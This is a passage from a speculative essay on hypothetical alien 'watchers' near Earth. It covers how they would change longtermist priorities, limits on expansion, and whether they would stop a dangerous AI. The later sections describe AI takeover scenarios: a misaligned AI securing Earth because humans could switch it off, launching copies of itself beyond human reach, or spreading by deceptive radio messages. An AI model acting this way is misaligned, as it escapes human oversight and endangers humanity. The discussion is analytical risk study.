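| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.35 | −0.35 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.5 | −0.45 | 1.45 | 1 |

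A negative loss is a gain. If the replacements were wiser than humans, an impartial utilitarian would have to regard human extinction as an improvement in the far future. If they filled the stars with suffering, extinction would be worse than in an empty universe. The loss from AI takeover is 1 in every row only because the example gives the AI's future a value of zero. MacAskill points out that an AI promoting something that involves a lot of suffering would be much worse than one promoting something worthless. If the AI's future had a value of, say, 0.2, the loss would be 0.8, and takeover would be less bad than extinction if the AI did more good than the replacements.

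These differences affect where effort should go. Let p be the probability that a civilization from Earth expands at all, and let a be the probability that it is aligned if it does, meaning that it pursues good values and not those of a misaligned AI. Then

E = p × a + (1 − p) × w

If p and a are both one half, adding ten percentage points to either one in an empty universe raises E by 0.05, so preventing extinction and improving alignment are equally worthwhile. With a replacement value of 0.45, ten more points of a still raise E by 0.05, but ten more points of p raise it by only 0.005. This is because half the expansions from Earth would be misaligned and worthless, which brings their average value down to 0.5, only slightly more than the aliens would achieve. If a fell below 0.45, raising p would lower E.

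This is why Riché says that, if his hypotheses hold, people who give great weight to the far future should try to raise the probability of alignment given that humanity expands. Preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics would lose most of its value for the very long run, though he adds that the ordinary reasons for it remain. Those reasons are strong, since either catastrophe could kill billions of people now alive. He also proposes a "Plan B" for AI safety, reducing the chance that a misaligned AI expands. Developers might, for instance, give early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space and remove it only once they could reliably correct the systems' goals. In the example, a misaligned AI that stayed at home would reduce the loss from 1 to 0.55, provided that others arrived and could use the resources.

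Replacement also affects how much risk is worth taking. In a 2022 essay that Riché quotes, Maxwell Tabarrok argued that evidence of common intelligent life should make longtermists, who give this weight to the far future, more willing to accept volatile paths. Suppose a cautious policy gives a future worth 0.5 for certain, and a bold one gives a 60 percent chance of 0.8 and a 40 percent chance of extinction. In an empty universe the bold policy is worth 0.48, so the cautious one is better. If the replacement value is 0.45, the bold policy is worth 0.66 and becomes the better choice.

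But if the bold policy fails by producing a misaligned AI that takes everything, nobody replaces humanity, and the policy is worth 0.48 again. Tabarrok's conclusion therefore supports gambling on advanced AI only if somebody would stop the AI after a failure.

Replacement value also doesn't justify treating the far future as unimportant. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. He held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. The difference between the wars shrinks if others would fill the gap. But for the deaths of about eight billion people to outweigh the remaining loss from a future of 10^38 minds, Bostrom's figure for the Virgo Supercluster, the replacements would have to match human use to within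 about one part in 10^28. For someone who simply adds up lives, then, replacement value can change which ways of helping the far future are best long before it makes the present more important than the far future.

### If the watchers allow humanity a thousandth

If watchers hold the whole territory and let humanity use a thousandth of it, and the other assumptions stay the same, the loss from extinction is 0.00055 and the loss from a misaligned AI that takes all of humanity's share is 0.001. The AI is still nearly twice as bad, but each loss is a thousand times smaller. These figures assume that the watchers confine the AI to that share, and that they or others would use 90 percent of it if humans died out. If they left it as an empty reserve, the loss from extinction would be the full 0.001.

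The watchers control the remaining 99.9 percent whatever happens on Earth. If they use it half as well as humans would, it is worth about 0.5, hundreds of times more than anything humans could add with their own share. Improving the watchers' use by about a tenth of one percent would then be worth as much as preventing human extinction. Vinding argues similarly, without the arithmetic, that if aliens far more powerful than humans are here and want to stay that way, most of humanity's influence on the long-term future may come through its influence on them.

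Humans could hardly force a watching civilization to do anything, but they might change what it expects. Vinding suggests, for example, that preparing to fight the watchers might lead them to expect more conflict with other expanding civilizations they have yet to meet, while a willingness to cooperate might lead them to expect more cooperation. The watchers would probably notice the attempt to influence them, but he argues that it would still be weak evidence about how real beings act when they are uncertain. This influence would outlast humanity because the watchers would keep what they had learned.

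It is hard to know which way humanity should try to influence the watchers. Vinding can imagine cases where it may be good for them to expect conflict and prepare to win, because distant civilizations are much worse than they are, even though cooperation sounds better. If nobody can tell which influence would be better, having influence has little expected value, however much territory it affects. Vinding says that if watchers existed, understanding them would probably be a top priority. He suggests reasoning from their silence, looking for patterns in reports of unusual sightings, and collecting new data with better sensors.

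He also thinks the possibility of watchers gives some reason to focus more on the near term. If they would run the distant future in much the same way whatever humans did, efforts to shape it would accomplish little, but helping people and animals alive now would do as much good as before. How far priorities shift depends on what the watchers leave undecided. A total utilitarian would still put the future first even if humans controlled only the Sun's output, and would put the near term first only if the watchers decided nearly everything, including what happened to humanity's own share.

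### Acting on a small probability

The weight these considerations deserve depends on how probable watchers are. Vinding offers some figures, but warns that they are loose guesses and that his case does not rest on them. He gives a 10 percent chance that at least one advanced civilization could have reached Earth by now. If one could have, he gives a 10 percent chance that it is here. To check the second figure, he considers how likely humans would be to keep probes around other living planets if they could, and finds 10 percent reasonable. Multiplying the two gives a prior of 1 percent, which is the probability before considering what people have or have not seen on Earth.

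He then supposes that nobody has seen anything truly unusual. With his one chance in ten that watchers would leave no trace, and a 98 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual without them, Bayes' rule gives

0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001

which is one chance in a thousand. He himself thinks the evidence looks more like occasional sightings of truly unusual objects. He puts the chance of that at 30 percent with watchers and 1.5 percent without them, which would raise the probability to about 17 percent. That step stands or falls with the sightings, and given AARO's findings the lower figure is the more reasonable reading of his own numbers.

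Even the lower figure depends heavily on the starting guess. Vinding grants that someone might defend a guess a few orders of magnitude below his. If the chance that anyone could have reached Earth were one in ten thousand, for instance, the same steps would give about one in a million. His figures are his own judgement, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of watchers barely changes the value of preventing extinction. If the loss from extinction is 0.55 without watchers and 0.00055 with them, the expected loss is 0.54945, a reduction of a tenth of one percent. The assumptions about distant civilizations, r and v, matter far more. Even if nobody is near Earth, they can change the result of extinction from a small gain to a loss greater than the value of the whole endowment.

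A stronger version of this reasoning is a wager. Human choices may decide everything if watchers don't control the future but make little difference if they do, so people who want to affect the long-term future should act as if watchers don't control it. Vinding thinks this is sensible but not decisive, partly because the people deciding are usually a small group with little control over humanity. It is unclear whether such a group would have more effect on human descendants than on watchers, who might be better informed about its actions, pay attention to more things at once and be less resistant to changing their minds.

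Vinding also describes a wager in the opposite direction. Watchers, if they exist, already have the power to shape a cosmic future, whereas humans are far from having it and may never get it. If humans' chance of getting it is low enough, the futures that watchers control could deserve more attention than the ones humans control, even though watchers are improbable. He considers the argument worth discussing but says he does not endorse it.

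Whether to focus on the watchers or on a human future depends largely on two probabilities, that watchers exist and that humans will shape a cosmic future themselves. Suppose the first is one in a thousand and the second is one in two. To have the same expected value, work aimed at the watchers would have to accomplish about 500 times as much if they exist as work aimed at a human future would if humans get one. If the human chance were only one in a hundred, the ratio would be about ten. If the watchers control many galaxies, a small change in what they do would affect a great deal, which might make up part of the difference. But humans know something about how to influence other humans, and have never knowingly influenced an alien.

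Many people would reject the whole exercise because they think tiny probabilities should not steer policy. They worry that any improbable scenario can dominate an expected-value calculation if its stakes are large enough, so decisions would depend on who imagines the biggest stakes. They also object that opposite scenarios are just as easy to invent. Watchers might reward a young civilization for openness or penalise it for drawing attention, and if nobody can say which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out.

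Vinding replies that people tend to consider only the most likely hypothesis and treat the rest as impossible, which would make serious risk analysis useless. He thinks even one chance in ten thousand would make the subject worth exploring, but he distinguishes this from giving it much weight in decisions. This is a fair argument for exploring the subject. Engineers designing a dam also take a one-in-a-thousand risk seriously, but they can base that number on records of past floods, and nobody has records of past watchers. A badly grounded probability can still justify a small inquiry, because little is lost if it turns out to be wrong. Cutting back protection against nuclear war or pandemics because somebody else might settle space would be a much larger step. If humanity died out and the guess was wrong, nobody would be left to correct it.

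## Limits on expansion and the choices left to Earth

Watchers could restrain Earth without destroying it by setting a limit and acting only if humans crossed it. The kind of limit would determine how much of the future remained open to humans. The danger of testing it would depend on why the watchers had set it and how well they could enforce it.

### Four kinds of limit

Watchers might forbid humans to settle beyond the solar system but let them do what they liked within it, perhaps even surround the Sun with solar collectors. Kelvin Long, an aerospace engineer, argues in an essay on the website Centauri Dreams that a civilization under observation eventually reaches a point where the observers either let it expand outward or confine it to its own system. He thinks humanity may be only decades from that point.

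Watchers might instead forbid visible engineering. Humans could then spread to other stars, as Vinding's quiet expansionists do, provided that nobody could see the difference from far away. Their civilization could still be rich, since a millionth of the light from every star in the Milky Way is tens of thousands of times the Sun's entire output. But they could not enclose the Sun, which a ban on outside settlement would allow, so neither limit is stricter in every respect.

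The watchers could also give humans a fixed share of the galaxy, such as a thousandth of its stars (about 250 million), and let them do as they pleased there. The limit would be easy to obey at first. As the settlers filled their territory, they would have more reason and more power to cross the border, so the watchers would have to guard it more closely.

Finally, watchers might allow entry on conditions. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes a "Galactic Club" of civilizations that admits Earth only after it completes a set of tasks that might be beyond human ability. The paper also mentions tests that silent observers could already be applying, such as sustainable development, political unity, or a serious effort to send messages to the stars. Unless somebody told them, humans could not know whether a limit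 was permanent or would end once they passed a test.

### Hanson's rule against colonies

In *Explaining All The Weird UFO Aliens*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tries to infer the watchers' rule from what they have not done. He supposes that some UFOs are alien visitors and observes that they don't seem to accomplish anything. They have built no settlements and extracted no resources. Most life and most human cultures have expanded into new niches when they could, and a tiny part of an old civilization could have colonized the galaxy in a tiny part of its history. He concludes that either no part of this civilization wants to colonize, or it has agreed on a rule against colonizing and enforces it.

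A rule against expansion would give the visitors a reason to come here. Many humans want to colonize space, and Hanson expects this to happen on a large scale in much less than a million years, which would undermine the rule. The visitors could most easily prevent colonization by destroying or conquering humanity. Since they have not, he concludes that they would rather persuade humans to follow the rule.

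Hanson compares the method to domestication. Social animals tend to defer to higher-status members and copy them, so the visitors stay nearby, look peaceful and impressive, and hide any details that humans might hate. Once people believe in the visitors and are inclined to defer to them, they will work out the rule for themselves. If enough humans defy the rule anyway, Hanson thinks the visitors "probably have a stick plan in reserve".

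Only the persuasion plan in this argument depends on UFO reports. If watchers are here, a rule against expansion is a reasonable explanation for why they have built nothing. Hanson says that readers must compare his account of the sightings with hallucinations, hoaxes and secret human organisations. Given AARO's findings, those explanations are much more likely.

His inference that the visitors are reluctant to use force is also weak. Humans cannot yet send anything that could settle another star system, so watchers who planned to destroy any civilization as soon as it launched a colony ship would have been just as peaceful so far.

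Some readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that there was a rule. One pointed out that humans have no rule against colonizing ants, but ants might see us as powerful beings with no interest in disturbing them. But people who don't care about ants still build roads over their nests, so indifference can explain why nobody has contacted Earth but not why nobody has used the stars. Another reader expects a civilization a million years ahead of ours to move to the black hole at the center of the galaxy, where he says it could get more energy than all the galaxy's stars have ever given off, and to visit planets like Earth only to learn. This explains the missing colonies without a rule, as long as every faction prefers the center, and it might leave humans free to settle everywhere else.

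### Why not leave a plain message?

The reader who mentioned ants also asked why the visitors don't put a big sign on Mars asking humans never to leave the Solar System. Others thought a ship parked over New York would be far more impressive than blurred lights. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* quotes a similar objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says aliens who wanted status would have much better strategies than "generating disreputable UFO stories", and that if they had no rule against interfering with us, they could simply rewrite our brains.

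Hanson answers with his general caution about predicting aliens, and adds in Overcoming Bias' *On UFO as Aliens Priors* that human societies also fight wars or stop having children, seemingly against their own interests. This is true, but it could be used to defend any behaviour equally well, so it doesn't particularly support the plan he proposes. His suggestion that the visitors are hiding repulsive details doesn't help much either, because, as the same reader noted, a bare request to stay home would not reveal any.

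The objection seems right about persuasion, because a rule can only deter people who know about it. If watchers relied on voluntary obedience, they would have to announce the rule before anyone could break it. Silence makes more sense if they have no rule for Earth, or if they are ready to use force.

The watchers may also see no need to hurry. Long puts Voyager 1 at 165 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 0.06 percent of the way to the nearest star. They could wait to send a message until humans built something capable of settling another system, so the lack of a sign on Mars today is only weak evidence that humans would get no warning.

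### Why watchers might set a limit

Watchers might want to prevent rivals. In a 2022 post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson imagines rare civilizations that expand quietly, mainly to preserve a natural universe and stop grabby civilizations from arising in their territory. In a 2015 post in the same collection, he considers civilizations that send out self-replicating probes just to destroy any planet with advanced technology. He thinks this would be unstable, because eventually one of the destroyers would try growing rapidly in a region it seemed to control, and once it succeeded, the others would have little chance of stopping it.

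If that is right, fear of rivals alone cannot explain an untouched galaxy, since a civilization that feared them would do better to use the territory. Watchers who leave the stars alone probably value them untouched, or have some other reason to avoid being seen. They might object to human colonies even if humans could never threaten them, and would be unlikely to offer humans a fixed share.

Another motive is to protect other life. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilizations, which value only their own interests, from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. A universalist civilization that valued lives might destroy humans because it could support more lives with the same resources. One that valued civilizations would prefer humanity to survive and change its ways, but might destroy humanity to protect others if it thought change was impossible.

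Baum and colleagues think such a strike would be particularly likely early in a civilization's expansion, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. They suggest humanity may just be entering this period, since greenhouse gases are changing the atmosphere in ways that distant observers could detect. They therefore advise humans to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization and to cut emissions, though they acknowledge much stronger reasons for cutting them.

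They assign no probabilities and warn that describing many harmful scenarios doesn't mean harm is likely. They also give a reason for optimism. If exponential growth is unsustainable even across a galaxy, most long-lived civilizations should have learned restraint. The exception is a civilization that expands as fast as it sustainably can and consumes whatever it finds.

Baum and colleagues' advice about appearances would mainly help with distant observers. Watchers near Earth would have seen the forests shrink and the factories spread, so only a real change in human conduct could reassure them. Baum and colleagues also advise against denying environmental damage in messages, because the recipients might catch humans in a lie. Watchers who only wanted to protect other life would have no reason to keep humans away from lifeless systems if they trusted the settlers to stop there. This makes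 conditional entry more likely than a total ban.

Watchers who want to study Earth would have a reason to keep humanity alive, because a dead civilization has no new history to observe. In a 2021 post in *Our Future*, Hanson applies similar reasoning to the grabby civilizations he expects to pass by in about a billion years. They would want to know what other ambitious civilizations are like before meeting one, and would probably devote substantial resources to preserving humans if they had no other way to find out. He adds that better technology might let them find out in ways that are less pleasant for us. Watchers who want to study Earth are less likely to destroy it, but it's hard to say whether they would allow colonies. They might want to see what humans do with the stars, or to stop humans from disturbing other young civilizations they are studying.

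### Enforcing a limit across the galaxy

The zoo hypothesis explains why we see no sign of aliens by supposing that they avoid contact with Earth, as if it were a wildlife reserve. The arrangement would end if even one dissenter sent a message. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan says that aliens could enforce such a policy only if a single civilization is within contact range or if all civilizations accept a universal treaty.

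A universal treaty needs a common culture. An earlier paper had proposed that the galaxy's first civilization could provide one, because it might be alone for up to 300 million years and could then influence each newcomer from the start. Forgan checked whether its signals would arrive in time. For two civilizations that arise one after the other, he calculated

H = c² × t² − d²

Here c is the speed of light, t is the time between the dates when the two civilizations can first receive radio signals, and d is the distance between them. If H is positive, the older civilization's signals describing its customs can arrive before the younger one is able to receive any radio signals. If H is negative, they arrive only after that. For example, if a civilization can first receive radio signals 10,000 years after its predecessor and is 30,000 light years away, the predecessor's first greeting arrives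 20,000 years after the younger civilization starts to be able to listen.

Forgan first placed up to 10,000 civilizations at random in a ring of the galaxy and found that H kept switching between positive and negative. He then used more realistic simulations of how stars, planets and life develop. Even in a version where complex life was rare, the chain of influence broke at least once in each of the 30 runs. In a more crowded version, new civilizations appeared in quicker succession and the breaks were worse.

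Forgan's later study, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), counted how many separate groups of civilizations would form. When civilizations lasted an average of 100,000 years, there were usually about three groups, even in the most favourable case, where more than a thousand civilizations arose close together in time. A single group required many civilizations, average lifetimes of several million years, and gaps of no more than a few million years between arrivals. Forgan thinks it unlikely that so many civilizations would arise so close together. One group's ban on contact with primitive civilizations would probably run into trouble if another group disagreed.

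Forgan calls this a toy model. It ignores the motion of stars and describes only how groups begin. Groups could later meet and agree on a common policy, or one could impose its policy on the rest, which he considers the most likely origin of any galaxy-wide rule. He also accepts that Earth may lie inside the region of one conservative group.

Forgan's results are a problem for a galaxy-wide treaty, but much less of one for a single watching civilization that is already here. Hanson's story, in which one civilization arose a hundred million years before the others, would avoid most of the difficulty. Light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, so that civilization's probes could have been everywhere before anyone else appeared, if it survived and kept to the same policy. The long head start matters because Forgan found that a single very long-lived early civilization was not enough to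 unite the galaxy in his simulations.

Watchers enforcing a limit on Earth's expansion might have to wait centuries or millennia for instructions from their distant home. Hanson notes that the home authorities would also worry about the expedition going rogue. They would probably give it simple standing orders, so the watchers humans met might have no power to negotiate.

Stopping a human probe would be easiest near the Sun. Suppose humans launched one at 99 percent of the speed of light and the watchers sent an interceptor a year later at 99.9 percent. The interceptor would need 110 years to catch up. If they instead sent a radio warning to machines at the probe's destination, it would arrive before the probe only if the destination was more than about 99 light years away. Watchers close enough to see the launch being prepared would not have to chase the probe or race it with a warning.

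Long considers a physical barrier impractical. Even a shell of very light material 100 meters thick, placed at a hundred times Earth's distance from the Sun, would have about three times the Sun's mass and would disturb the planets' orbits. He thinks patrolling probes or sabotage would be more practical. Human spacecraft might never exceed a certain speed, or might keep failing where nobody could determine the cause. After enough expensive failures, governments would give up and people would conclude that interstellar travel was impossible. Humans would be unable to reach other stars, but they might never suffer any other punishment or learn that anyone had stopped them.

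Long proposes putting sensors on probes to detect nearby objects and interference. But spacecraft often fail for ordinary reasons. Engineers traced a recent serious computer fault on Voyager 1, for example, to a faulty chip. Sabotage would be plausible only if well-tested craft kept failing at the same distance or speed with no known physical cause.

### Earth's four options

Humans could expand openly, expand quietly, wait while seeking contact, or stay home. Whether each choice would break a limit depends on which limit the watchers had set:

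| Choice | No settlement beyond the Solar System | No visible engineering | Fixed share | Entry on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand openly | Breach | Breach | Allowed inside the share | Breach until Earth qualifies |
| Expand quietly | Breach | Allowed | Allowed inside the share | Probably a breach until Earth qualifies |
| Wait and seek contact | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, and might reveal the border | Allowed, and might reveal the conditions |
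| Stay home | Allowed | Allowed if the Sun looks unchanged | Allowed, but leaves the share unused | Allowed, but Earth may never join |

Quiet expansion could hide human settlements from distant strangers and would obey a ban on visible engineering, but it would not hide anything from watchers near Earth. Humans would also face Forgan's problem in keeping their own colonies quiet. Messages from Earth would take a thousand years to reach a colony a thousand light years away, and the colony could develop very different ideas about what it was allowed to build.

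Waiting and staying home also require everyone on Earth to cooperate. If one company or country launched a colony ship without permission, the watchers might hold all humans responsible. This gives nations a reason to agree on rules for interstellar launches before such launches become possible. Long similarly recommends reforming the United Nations to prepare for either contact or confinement.

If the watchers were already here, humans could seek contact easily, without broadcasting to distant stars, because the watchers could probably read a public statement addressed to them. Baum and colleagues recommend limiting first messages to simple mathematics and leaving out human biology, which a hostile recipient could use to design a weapon. But nearby watchers could learn human biology without a message. Humans could use the statement to ask whether a limit on expansion existed and what they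 would have to do to change it. If nobody answered, humans would have learned little, because the watchers might not exist, might not care, or might not want to reply.

Small probes would be a better test than a colony ship, though even they could look threatening. Long calculates that a one-ton probe traveling at 5 percent of the speed of light would carry about as much energy as 27 million tons of TNT, roughly 1,100 times the yield of the first nuclear test. He suggests that a probe that brakes at its destination would be more reassuring, but it would still cross most of the distance at full speed. Humans could reduce the danger further by announcing the route and choosing a system without life.

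If humans stayed home, they would still have the Sun, which could support an enormous population. They might also affect the wider universe a little. Hanson suggests in *Our Future* that civilizations that never expand could send messages to several expanding ones and help them coordinate before they meet.

### How dangerous retaliation would have to be

Suppose that there is a 0.001 chance that watchers exist and would retaliate against open expansion. Let successful open expansion be worth 1, and let waiting be worth 0.99, because it delays settlement but avoids retaliation. If C is the harm from retaliation, in addition to losing the prize, the expected value of open expansion is

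0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × C

This is less than 0.99 only if C is greater than 9, so waiting is better only if the loss from retaliation is more than nine times the value of the prize.

For someone who mainly values the far future, extinction would not be a large enough loss to make waiting better. It would mean losing the prize, but the deaths themselves would add almost nothing to C compared with such a large future. Retaliation would have to produce something far worse than an empty future, such as suffering on a cosmic scale. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today could reach the opposite conclusion. They might value settling the galaxy only a tenth as much as saving everyone now living. Retaliation that killed everyone would then be a loss ten times as large as the prize, and waiting would be better.

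Other figures change the result considerably. In the last column, 1 is the value of successful expansion and 0 is the value of a future with nothing in it:

| Chance that watchers exist and retaliate | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the result of retaliation is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | −99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | −9 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |
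| 0.001 | 0 | −999 |

A 0.001 chance of retaliation is high compared with the earlier estimates. If the probability that watchers exist is one in a thousand, and one in ten of them would retaliate, the chance is 0.0001, and waiting looks much worse.

A value of 0.99 for waiting implies an extremely long wait, because at Bostrom's exchange rate a loss of 1 percent corresponds to a delay of 10 million years. A delay of a thousand years loses only a millionth of what humans could have had, so its value is 0.999999. At these odds, waiting a thousand years is better than leaving now even if retaliation would take away only slightly more than a thousandth of what humans could have had. Never leaving gives up almost everything, and only an unimaginably terrible retaliation would justify it at the same odds.

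These figures assume that the danger disappears after the wait. If humans learn nothing and the watchers are just as hostile a thousand years later, humans have lost a little time and gained no safety. But if retaliation means extinction, removing more than a thousandth of the danger is enough to justify a thousand-year wait. Contact, better telescopes or a few test probes might achieve that.

Staying on one planet for longer also has risks unrelated to aliens. If it added a 1% chance of extinction from some other cause, waiting would again be worth about 0.99, and the loss from retaliation would again have to be about nine times the prize. Humans could avoid most of this risk by settling the Solar System while they waited, since none of the four limits would clearly forbid small settlements there.

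### Speeding up AI as a defence

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that any advanced alien civilization humans meet will probably be a superintelligent machine and a threat to human existence. He therefore suggests that humanity should develop its own AI faster, because it may need AI to detect and resist such a civilization. He thinks restricting AI could eventually be fatal, whereas building it would give humanity at least a small chance of survival.

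One of Naudé's arguments uses the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. Under this hypothesis, civilizations cannot be certain of one another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly become strong, so each has a reason to hide and to destroy any others it finds. In the simplified game that he adapts from earlier work, Earth chooses whether to broadcast its presence. If it does, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. They get nothing from replying or staying silent, but a positive payoff from striking, because it removes a possible future enemy. Since they would strike, Earth should stay silent in this game.

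This result depends on the payoffs. The game assumes the aliens gain nothing from friendly contact and lose nothing by attacking. If they valued trade or knowledge more than removing a weak neighbour, or if an attack exposed them to a stronger enemy, they would do better not to strike. Naudé himself says that a civilization would be careful about striking if doing so might reveal its location.

A watching presence would also be evidence that the game doesn't apply to Earth. The watchers would have found humanity long ago and could have destroyed it at almost no risk. If they haven't, they don't have the priorities the game assumes, or at least see no need to act yet.

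Naudé also argues that civilizations must expand because resources are finite and rivals may take whatever they leave. He cites Bostrom's figure for the lives lost with each century of delay, and Hanson's estimate that humans should meet a grabby civilization in around 500 million years. With the meeting that far away, the argument supports building advanced technology eventually but gives little reason to hurry. Spending an extra fifty years making AI safe would use one ten-millionth of the time available, while a rushed and badly controlled AI could end humanity's future long before any aliens arrived.

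A threat from civilizations near Earth would be more urgent, but a faster start would probably achieve even less, since they would be millions of years ahead. A faster start could help if technology has a ceiling that a superintelligence would reach quickly. Hanson thinks expanding civilizations would come close to that ceiling after a few million years. Even if Earth's technology caught up, the watchers would begin with far more territory and equipment.

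Naudé also recommends keeping radio silence and, following Baum and colleagues, avoiding the appearance of a rapidly expanding civilization. This fits poorly with his advice to speed up AI and economic growth. If nearby watchers reasoned as the dark forest hypothesis predicts, a sudden leap in human technology would lead them to strike. Radio silence would hardly hide the data centers and power plants from observers in the Solar System. Naudé describes his paper as a thought experiment, and he accepts that human fears may be a poor guide to alien machines, which might prefer to collaborate or to avoid one another.

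### Whether expanding civilizations would seek coexistence

Civilizations that want to keep expanding may have good reasons to coexist. They will eventually meet others that are also expanding, and a fight over territory can benefit only one side, whereas an agreement to share it can benefit both. A civilization that expected such meetings might expand quietly from the beginning. If it rebuilt every star, the region would be less attractive to share, stronger civilizations could see it from far away, and its neighbours might think it wanted everything for itself.

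Hanson gives a further reason for restraint in *Our Future*. Where three civilizations border one another, two can join forces and take territory from the third, so each should try to seem similar to the others to be chosen as an ally. He also describes a much worse possibility, in which civilizations can move weapons quickly over long distances and attackers have an advantage. Fear of unknown neighbours may then lead them to spend most of their resources preparing for wars that never happen.

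Both outcomes are speculative, but they suggest that humans should make their intentions easy to check. They could publish their plans, settle lifeless systems first and leave nearby stars looking as they do now. These steps would make an agreement easier if the watchers wanted coexistence. They would not protect humanity from watchers who wanted a monopoly, but neither would a few more decades of rapid growth. The case for coexistence is strongest between civilizations of similar strength, which can hurt or help each other. Humans could not yet do much to hurt or help the watchers, so they would have to hope that the watchers treated newcomers well out of curiosity, principle or concern for their reputation.

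## Whether the watchers would stop a dangerous AI

A limit on expansion would apply to machines as well as people, and a superintelligence might try to leave the Solar System long before human settlers could. In 2025, the economist James Miller argued that if aliens are already observing Earth while mostly hiding, they are unlikely to let humans create a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of a misaligned AI, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips and could consume the galaxy. He gives this as one reason to broadcast a warning about AI to the stars.

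In another essay, Vinding reaches a similar conclusion without starting from AI. He supposes that UFOs belong to an advanced intelligence that mostly controls this corner of the universe. It would want to stay in control, so he predicts that it would stop humans from developing technology that could compete with its own, unless the two sides' ultimate aims became similar enough.

Even if both are right, humans might not survive. To save humanity from its own AI, the watchers would have to notice the danger, object to it, be able to stop it, act before humanity was lost, and use means that spared humans. Miller finds it unclear whether they would stop us peacefully or by "total annihilation".

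### Noticing the danger and having the power to stop it

A misaligned AI may look harmless until it acts. Its makers would have trained and tested it and would believe it shared their goals, so watchers would have to understand it better than its makers did to recognize the danger before it acted. They could probably do that if they could read the contents of every data center. With a few telescopes in the outer Solar System, they would see only the results, such as unannounced rocket launches.

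One reader of Miller's proposal asked why aliens would need a warning, since they presumably know exactly what is happening here. The answer in the discussion was that nearby aliens cannot yet know how reckless humans will be with other life. That seems right, although watchers who had seen many young civilizations build AI might predict the outcome well.

The watchers' power is easier to accept. Vinding expects the probes of a civilization millions of years ahead to be far more powerful than any self-improving AI on Earth, and he speculates that a one-meter orb could hold more computing power than Earth has today. But a quiet civilization may keep its outposts small, and the AI would be growing. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines consume Mercury in about 31 years. If the nearest reinforcements were 100 light years away, a call for help and the voyage here would take at least 200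 years. The outpost would have to deal with the AI alone, perhaps by copying its own machines, and this would be easiest while the AI was still confined to Earth.

So watchers who doubted their strength should act early, but confident ones could wait, and waiting would be worse for humans.

### Why expansion is the likelier trigger

Misalignment matters to an AI's makers, but watchers have their own interests. An AI that has killed its makers is as dangerous to a neighbour as one that serves them faithfully if both aim to take over the galaxy. The watchers' likely motives for limiting expansion, such as fear of rivals or a wish to keep the stars untouched, all concern what leaves Earth.

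Long compares aliens observing human technology to the Allies, who monitored German nuclear research during the Second World War. The Allies feared what a German bomb would do to them, and had no reason to ask whether the research was safe for Germans. Long also cites the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which an alien visitor says he does not care how humans run their affairs but will have the whole planet burned to a cinder if they extend their violence beyond it.

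Vinding thinks a civilization able to visit Earth would most plausibly be artificial, or at least have redesigned itself beyond its original form. If its machines once displaced the creatures that built them, it might see AI displacing humans as an ordinary stage of development.

If the watchers step in only when an AI expands into space, they would probably be too late to help. An AI that aimed to expand across the galaxy would have good reasons to secure Earth first, since humans could switch it off or build a rival. By the time its probes reached a boundary at the edge of the Solar System, humans would probably have lost control of Earth and might be dead. But an AI that was still weak might launch copies of itself early to put them beyond human reach, which would alert the watchers while people could still benefit.

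Miller suggests another exception, though he doesn't present it as one. He thinks an AI would spread fastest by radio, sending a message that tricks a distant civilization into building a copy of it. Watchers could chase a probe but could not overtake a radio signal, so they would have to jam the transmitter, warn every possible recipient in advance, or stop the AI before it sent anything. Humans already own powerful transmitters, so an AI could send such a message soon after it escaped control. Watchers who took this danger seriously would have a selfish reason to act while the AI was still on Earth. How seriously they took it would depend on whether any civilization in the galaxy would run a program from strangers.

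The result for humans depends on what exactly the watchers forbid:

| Watchers' policy | If the AI is misaligned | If the AI serves humans well |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whatever leaves the Solar System | The AI keeps Earth, and humans have probably lost it | Humans and their AI prosper at home |
| Stop any technology that could rival their own | Humans survive without the AI | Humans survive without the AI |
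| Stop only AIs that turn against their makers | Humans survive | Humans and their AI may expand |
| Destroy the source of any threat | Both perish | Both perish |

People who hope for rescue usually imagine watchers who stop only AIs that turn against their makers. Such watchers would have to care how an AI treats its makers. They might care for a selfish reason, if they took an AI's betrayal of its makers as a sign of how it would treat the watchers, but few of the motives discussed so far would make them care. The policy in Vinding's prediction saves humans only as a side effect, and it would stop an AI that could cure diseases as firmly as one that meant to kill everyone. His exception for converging aims would not help much, because an AI that shared human aims perfectly could still have very different aims from the watchers.

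Watchers who decided to block rival technology would still have to choose how. Long's reason for secrecy is that merely seeing an unknown technology may be enough for a curious species to develop it. Watchers who accepted this would prefer hidden sabotage to sending a fleet over the data centers. They could make chips fail or corrupt a model's training, and engineers would blame ordinary faults. But people would try again, so the watchers would have to continue for as long as anyone knew how to build an AI. Destroying humanity would remove the need for sabotage. Watchers who valued humans, even only as research subjects, might continue the sabotage instead, but those who saw us only as possible rivals might choose to destroy us.

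### The catastrophes that nobody prevented

If watchers are here, they let the atomic bombs fall on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they did nothing about either world war or the great plagues. Critics can fairly ask why they would step in to stop a dangerous AI.

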